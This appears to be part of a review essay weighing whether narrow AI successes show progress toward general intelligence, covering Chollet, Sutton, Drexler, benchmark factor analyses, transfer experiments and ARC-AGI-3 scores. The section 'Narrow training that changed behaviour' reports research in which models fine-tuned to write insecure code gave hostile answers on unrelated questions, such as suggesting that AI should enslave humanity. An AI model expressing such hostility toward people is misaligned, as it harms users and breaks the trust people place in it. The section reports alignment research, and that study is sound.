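Chollet's argument is strong against AlphaZero, which played 44 million games to learn chess. It is harder to apply to language models, because they learn in two stages. Training takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which makes them look very inefficient, but a trained model can sometimes pick up a new task from two or three examples. The model scores badly if its training counts as experience, but the amount of training per task is much smaller if it counts as prior knowledge shared across thousands of tasks. People also start with much prior knowledge, including whatever evolution contributed.

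The range of a system's skills also matters, not just how efficiently it learns them. A system that learned a million skills inefficiently might still do most of the work that people want done. It would be general in the sense that it can do many things, but not in Chollet's sense, which depends on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

### The AI effect

People who take narrow success more seriously often complain that critics change the standard after each success. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a pattern, now known as the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A well-known version, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the standard example, and the same thing happened with speech recognition and reading printed text.

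Those who treat narrow success as evidence argue that many people sincerely believed the tasks machines have mastered needed intelligence, and dropped that belief only because machines succeeded. If critics always do this, no result could change their minds, and their scepticism is not evidence about the machines.

Sometimes it's right to stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence. After Deep Blue, anyone who had thought that chess needed a general method had good reason to drop the idea. Roitblat defends changing the standard on similar grounds, arguing that solving a problem doesn't mean solving it with general intelligence.

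Probability theory can help distinguish a fair revision from an excuse. If success at a task is equally likely with and without a general method, so is failure. Anyone who dismisses a success for this reason should also give no weight to earlier failures at the same task. Dreyfus did not meet this standard in the 1960s, when he cited the poor play of chess programs as a sign that the field had stalled. If their poor play was evidence that AI was making little progress, their later improvement was at least some evidence that it was making more.

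A critic can also avoid the problem by naming a task in advance. Bar-Hillel did this with his sentence about a box and a pen, and language models now routinely handle sentences like it. Roitblat notes that ten models scored above 85 percent on WinoGrande, which tests the use of everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. He thinks word associations may explain some of those scores. Even if they do, translation programs no longer have the limitation that Bar-Hillel considered decisive.

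### Sutton on general methods

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton drew a more positive lesson from narrow projects. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building in what people knew about the subject. This helped at first, but search and learning methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on such methods and stop trying to write human knowledge into programs.

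If he is right, narrow projects are a way to test methods. Each project produces a system that does only one thing, but a method that succeeds in several unrelated fields probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any of them. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, the field in which Bar-Hillel had warned against trusting first steps. Within three years it was the basis of GPT-3.

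*On the construction of artificial general intelligence* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that the field's founders studied narrow problems hoping to find principles that would generalise, but that decades of work on chess produced programs useless for anything else. This is true of the programs, but Sutton's claim is about methods, so his essay and the paper are partly about different things.

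Sutton's account also has weaknesses. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search, although it also relied on thousands of hand-chosen chess patterns. Language models depend on human knowledge too, even if nobody enters it rule by rule. And he chose four fields in which the lesson holds. In aircraft collision avoidance, by contrast, experts still chose the variables and spent 15 months tuning the penalties. Even if Sutton is right about which methods will win, he doesn't say how much more computing power or how many new ideas general intelligence would take. So the success of search in chess could be good evidence that search is worth developing but weak evidence that general intelligence is near.

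### Drexler's collection of services

All these arguments treat general intelligence as something a single system either has or lacks. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pointed out that people mostly want particular jobs done, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and that a separate AI service can do each one. Developing new services is also a set of jobs, which AI can gradually take over. Drexler concluded that a large collection of services, and the ability to produce more, could do everything people expect from general intelligence without a single all-purpose agent.

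On this view, each narrow success adds a piece to the total, but the pieces are not equally important. A collection of services built entirely by hand would always be incomplete, and it would fail at any task nobody had prepared for. The ability to learn unfamiliar tasks would come almost entirely from the part that develops new services, so a success there matters much more than another translation program.

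Green and colleagues' coding agent, which wrote specialised logic solvers, is a small working example of such a part. The solvers were narrow, and almost all the generality was in the agent. But people had already formulated the problems, so the agent only had to write the solvers.

Robin Hanson expected a broad AI to combine many tools, which resembles Drexler's picture, but he thought the difficulty of combining them would slow everything down. *Position* (2026) argues for systems of cooperating AI agents on the grounds that making a single model larger brings smaller and smaller gains.

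### Two successes in numbers

Most of these disagreements are about how probable a success would have been without progress in general methods. Moravec and Chollet give reasons to think success at games was fairly probable anyway. Sutton's argument suggests that repeated success by the same method in unrelated fields was less probable. We can compare such claims using likelihood ratios, as long as the hypothesis is definite.

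Suppose the hypothesis is that, within ten years of a given success, one program will be able to learn most unfamiliar office work about as quickly as a person can. Someone gives this a 10 percent chance before the success. All the probabilities that follow are assumptions chosen to illustrate the reasoning.

Deep Blue's win might have had a probability of 0.95 if the hypothesis was true and 0.9 if it was false, since fast hardware and chess knowledge were enough in either case. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the win raises belief in the hypothesis from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. A reader in 1958 who agreed with Newell, Shaw and Simon about chess might have put the probability of a win at 0.1 if the hypothesis was false. The ratio would then be 9.5, and the win would raise the belief from 10 percent to 51 percent.

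The second probability should usually be high, because impressive narrow results were evidently quite common without a general method. Between the 1950s and 1990s, programs proved theorems, won at checkers, matched specialists at prescribing antibiotics and beat the world chess champion. None of these successes led within ten years to a program that could learn most kinds of unfamiliar work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning results contain more information, because several facts about them would be less likely without a general method. In this table, each pair of probabilities assumes that the facts in the rows above are already known:

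| Fact | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matched the best planners on 360 new tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13 |
| Nobody gave it a heuristic or search program | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 19 |
| It solved only 6 percent fewer tasks with scrambled names | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 25 |
| The same model also does many unrelated tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 33 |

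The ratios multiply to about 4.5. The score alone raises the belief by three percentage points, and most of the increase comes from the small amount of engineering for planning, the good results on unfamiliar versions of the tasks, and the model's breadth. Deep Blue would do badly on the second and fourth rows, because it needed years of work on chess and could do nothing else. Both facts are slightly more likely if no general method is near, so including them would probably bring the belief back to 10 percent or a little below.

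The result for Gemini also depends on how Google trained it, which outsiders don't know. If the training included many planning puzzles, the second ratio would be about 1, and the final belief would be 24 percent instead of 33.

People also tend to hear about successes and not failures. Suppose researchers try 20 hard tasks, and each has a 10 percent chance of success without a general method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. A headline about that one success is therefore weak evidence of a general method, even though success at that particular task was unlikely. Someone who had chosen the task before seeing any results could give the success much more weight.

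### What researchers think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities, just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

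News reports usually apply the 76 percent figure to all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76 percent may also describe a smaller group with a particular interest in the subject.

The question was also about whether larger versions of current systems would be enough. A researcher could think that further ideas are needed too and still regard AlphaGo or GPT-3 as real progress. Many respondents seemed to expect a mixture of methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic ones, such as logic solvers and classical planners.

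Of the respondents who answered, three-quarters also agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. The report warns that a test result may not carry over to new subjects, and that a measure stops being a good one when developers aim for it. Mitchell and Roitblat make similar arguments.

The survey is now fairly old for this field. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of current systems. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did very well on the competition's planning tasks, came out later. Panel members have continued the discussion in public. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), for example, presents a conversation about AGI between Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell.

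Even the people who worked on the report disagree. In Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, Rodney Brooks says that people accept the hype about AI too readily in public discussion. In the same article, Henry Kautz says that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because their perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. According to TechSpot, Russell told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling had seemed misplaced to him. Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook with Russell and contributed to the panel's chapter on AGI. In 2023, he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

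Forecasts vary just as much, and they depend on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). When researchers were asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the median date was 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

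## Measurements of whether skills rise together and transfer

Researchers can test some of these arguments by measurement. If one general ability underlies models' skills, models that are better at mathematics should usually be better at programming too, and training in one subject should improve performance in others. A general system should also be able to handle tasks that neither its developers nor its training data prepared it for.

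### Finding a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single ability, which he called *g*, influenced all the scores. Researchers now ask whether the same is true of language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test.

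Here are invented scores for six models:

| Model | Generation | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | Older | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | Older | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| D | Newer | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| E | Newer | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| F | Newer | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The correlation between two tests, r, is 1 if their scores rise in perfect step, 0 if they show no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in step as the other rises. Every pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.855. Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis look for a weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If all k tests have the same positive correlation r with one another and the same spread of scores, the best sum is simply their average, and its share of the variation is

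share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For three tests and r = 0.855, one factor accounts for 90 percent of the variation among the six models. But every older model averages 30 across the tests and every newer one averages 80, so this factor measures only which generation a model belongs to. Within each generation, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5, so models that are better at one test tend to be worse at another. Someone who saw only the 90 percent figure could easily mistake general progress between generations for a single ability.

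### What studies of language models found

Two early studies reached different answers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, which together explained 82 percent of the variation, though the largest explained only 33 percent. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variation across 12 tests, and a weaker, more specific one. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the second paper preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what it had measured. It interpreted the test results as mostly reflecting knowledge the models had acquired, and found little sign that they could reason about new problems.

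More recent studies have also found one large factor. It accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70 percent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also found up to two smaller factors. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent. These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the choice of tests and test-takers. The neuropsychological study attributes its 75 percent partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

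Krakauer checked how much of the factor came from newer models being better at everything. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the largest factor explained 90 percent of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each score was above or below the line, which reduced the share to 77 percent. So, unlike the six invented models, real models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others even after he allowed for release date. But a straight line can't remove every common cause. For example, companies often release a large and a small model at about the same time, and the large one is usually better at most things.

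Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the largest factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He acknowledges that the later group contains only four models. His other evidence is that most correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, once he had removed the general factor. Removing that factor would produce a similar average anyway. If five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. A model above zero on one benchmark must therefore be below zero on others, and the average correlation comes out near −0.25.

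### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch says the index can compare models even when they were released too far apart in time for any single benchmark to separate them all. Few models have results on all 41 benchmarks, so Epoch relies on overlaps. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place both models and all three benchmarks on a common scale. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those the index ranks, funded the paper that explains the method.

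An S-shaped curve for each benchmark, like the one in item response theory, converts the index into an expected score. Suppose the curve for one benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^((140 − ECI) / 10))

The expected score would then be 50 percent for a model with an ECI of 140, 73 percent for one at 150, and 88 percent for one at 160. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

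The index can't show that general ability exists, because it would give each model a single number even if the benchmarks had little in common. The evidence has to come from correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, meaning that models typically rank in broadly the same order on both. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch warns that comparing models with a wide range of release dates raises these figures, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

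Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the common factor explained about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker pattern was on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

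Later results fit the same pattern. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a maths score of 160 means that a model does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored higher in software engineering, and lower in maths, than their general scores predict. The maths gap may be closing, since it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

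### One ability or many

A common factor can arise without a single underlying ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that people's test scores could correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Language models' scores can also correlate because developers train the models on much of the same internet text, make them larger, and know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at.

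Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at everything only because developers work on everything. Epoch points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A common factor in those scores is therefore weak evidence for either, with a likelihood ratio near 1.

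The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on making Claude good at coding did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is also evidence for the contingent world, though training on that material could still improve other skills. If the contingent world is closer to the truth, models can keep getting broader, but developers will have to pay for each improvement separately.

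These studies provide little evidence about single-task systems. AlphaGo, for example, could not attempt a coding test or a knowledge quiz, so it would have only one score. The studies found the common factor in models that developers had built to do many things. They also compared different models, so they cannot show how improving one skill would affect a model's other skills. To find that out, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

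### Training on mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. The training method predicted transfer better than a model's size or design did.

Those models differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward if the final answer was right. Each figure below is an average percentage over four benchmarks:

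| Type of task | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both nearly doubled the mathematics score. But supervised fine-tuning lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.0.

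Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a set of questions about planning. The original model scored 10.7 there, and the two trained models scored 68.6 and 65.4. The original model may have scored so low because it often failed to answer in the required form, in which case part of the improvement came from learning that form. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average for other reasoning from 36.6 to 46.2, and supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5.

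Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning because it changed the model less. It did cause a smaller shift in the probabilities the model gave to different words. However, one measure of change in the model's internal activity does not explain the difference in scores. On the tasks that needed little reasoning, that measure was almost the same for both methods (36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for supervised fine-tuning), but the scores were 53.2 and 21.1.

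Training on mathematics alone can therefore help with other subjects, at least in this model. But the gain was about 26 points in mathematics and only 10 in other reasoning, excluding ACPBench. The model had also been trained on text about many subjects, so the mathematics training may have helped it use what it already knew. A program trained only on mathematics would not have had that knowledge.

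### A planning model outside its own domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found no successful transfer between planning domains. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on 40,000 tasks from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, each paired with a plan from a classical planner. They then tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same domains and 500 from two others, Rover and Briefcase, and checked every plan with a validation program.

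The model produced valid plans for 82.9 percent of the new tasks in the ten familiar domains and for none in the two unfamiliar ones. Most of its failed plans used the correct format and broke few rules about when an action is possible, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned to write actions that were possible in a new domain, but not to choose useful ones.

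Three variations on the training helped to show what the model relied on:

| Training | Familiar domains (%) | Unfamiliar domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names and format | 82.9 | 0 |
| Random names, different for every task | 71.4 | 0 |
| Plans without step numbers and brackets | 72.2 | 0 |
| Same short format, with rewards for valid plans | 78.1 | 0 |

Some individual scores changed much more than the averages did. With random names, the model's score in a domain called Maintenance fell from 98 percent to 0, while its Blocksworld score rose from 90 percent to 100. Removing the step numbers and brackets cut the Blocksworld score to 4 percent, even though the plans still meant the same thing. Rewarding the model for valid plans brought the score back up to 92 percent.

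Reinforcement learning helped with other subjects in the mathematics experiment but not here. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. Huan and colleagues used a model about eight times as large, and it had not first learned to copy plans. Their planning test also consisted of separate questions, whereas here a single wrong step makes a whole plan invalid.

The 500 unfamiliar tasks came from only two domains, so the result is less certain than the number of tasks suggests. The untrained model also earned almost no reward when the researchers tried reinforcement learning without first showing it examples. It therefore probably produced very few valid plans in any domain, and the 0 percent result indicates that the training did not transfer, rather than that the model lost an ability it once had. Belcamino and colleagues add that a larger model or a wider range of domains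 might do better. Even so, the 82.9 percent result alone could have led someone to conclude that the model had learned to plan, and testing it on two more domains showed how limited that skill was.

### Narrow training that changed behaviour

Narrow training can also have broad effects unrelated to skill. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. Afterwards the models behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

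Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary in Japanese, reports the size of the effect in GPT-4o. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, while the original rarely did. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. For example, when researchers asked for philosophical reflections, the retrained model suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

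The effect did not appear when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, as a referee notes in the paper's *Peer Review File*. Models trained on either set of examples learned to write flawed code, so this skill alone can't explain the change in their other behaviour. The cause may be something they learned from supplying bad code to users who had not asked for it. Nature Asia reports that the effect also occurred in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it is still unclear how the effect spreads between tasks.

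The result is evidence that a language model's behaviour in different subjects is connected, but it is poor evidence that narrow work leads to general ability. GPT-4o could already converse and give advice before the training, whereas a chess program has no other behaviour for such training to change. The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4o became better at anything else.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

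Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has developed harder versions of his grid puzzles. Its staff test the puzzles on people first. Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. A player must learn what the moves do, work out the goal, and reach it. ARC Prize (2026) calls the games easy for people and keeps some of them hidden so that developers can't train models on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent at launch.

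Six months later, the best score was over a hundred times higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 3, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and determines how much of its earlier work it can use. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

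Newer models have since done better. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results that the foundation released on December 4, gives all the scores below except GPT-6 Astra's:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

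OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness made its models look worse than they were. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

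Both harnesses are defensible. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they have already tried, so denying a model its earlier reasoning may test its memory more than its ability to learn. The adapter's features are also general, unlike the chess patterns that Deep Blue's designers entered by hand. But each company designs its own adapter, which makes scores harder to compare, and ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to put companies on equal terms. Gemini 4 Argon's scores on the two harnesses differ by almost 48 points, so an ARC-AGI-3 score is of little use unless the harness is reported with it.

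Epoch's essay on Claudiness suggested checking whether scores on an unusual new test follow the common factor, and ARC-AGI-3 also offers a partial check of this. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had equal ECI scores, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores on the Standard harness are about 11 points apart. Two models are far too few to measure a correlation, but this pair suggests that equal general scores don't guarantee equal results on unfamiliar games.

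### Specialised systems on a test of generality

The ARC Prize Foundation also runs contests in which teams build systems specifically for its benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Three other teams passed 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, but its main prize remains unclaimed.

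These contest results make a high score weaker evidence of general intelligence. Tufa Labs' score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent on the Standard harness, though the conditions differed. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Such a small model is unlikely to be useful for much else. A specialised system can evidently solve puzzles it has never seen, as long as they are of a kind its developers anticipated.

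A frontier model's score is more informative because the same model performs many other tasks, though its developers may have trained it on similar games. Models also do better on some tests of unfamiliar tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) covers EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, models seemed to have trouble learning from experience on it.

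ARC Prize accepts that GPT-6 Astra's score was the best so far, but does not claim that the model is AGI. In its December results, it said that frontier AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. It is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.
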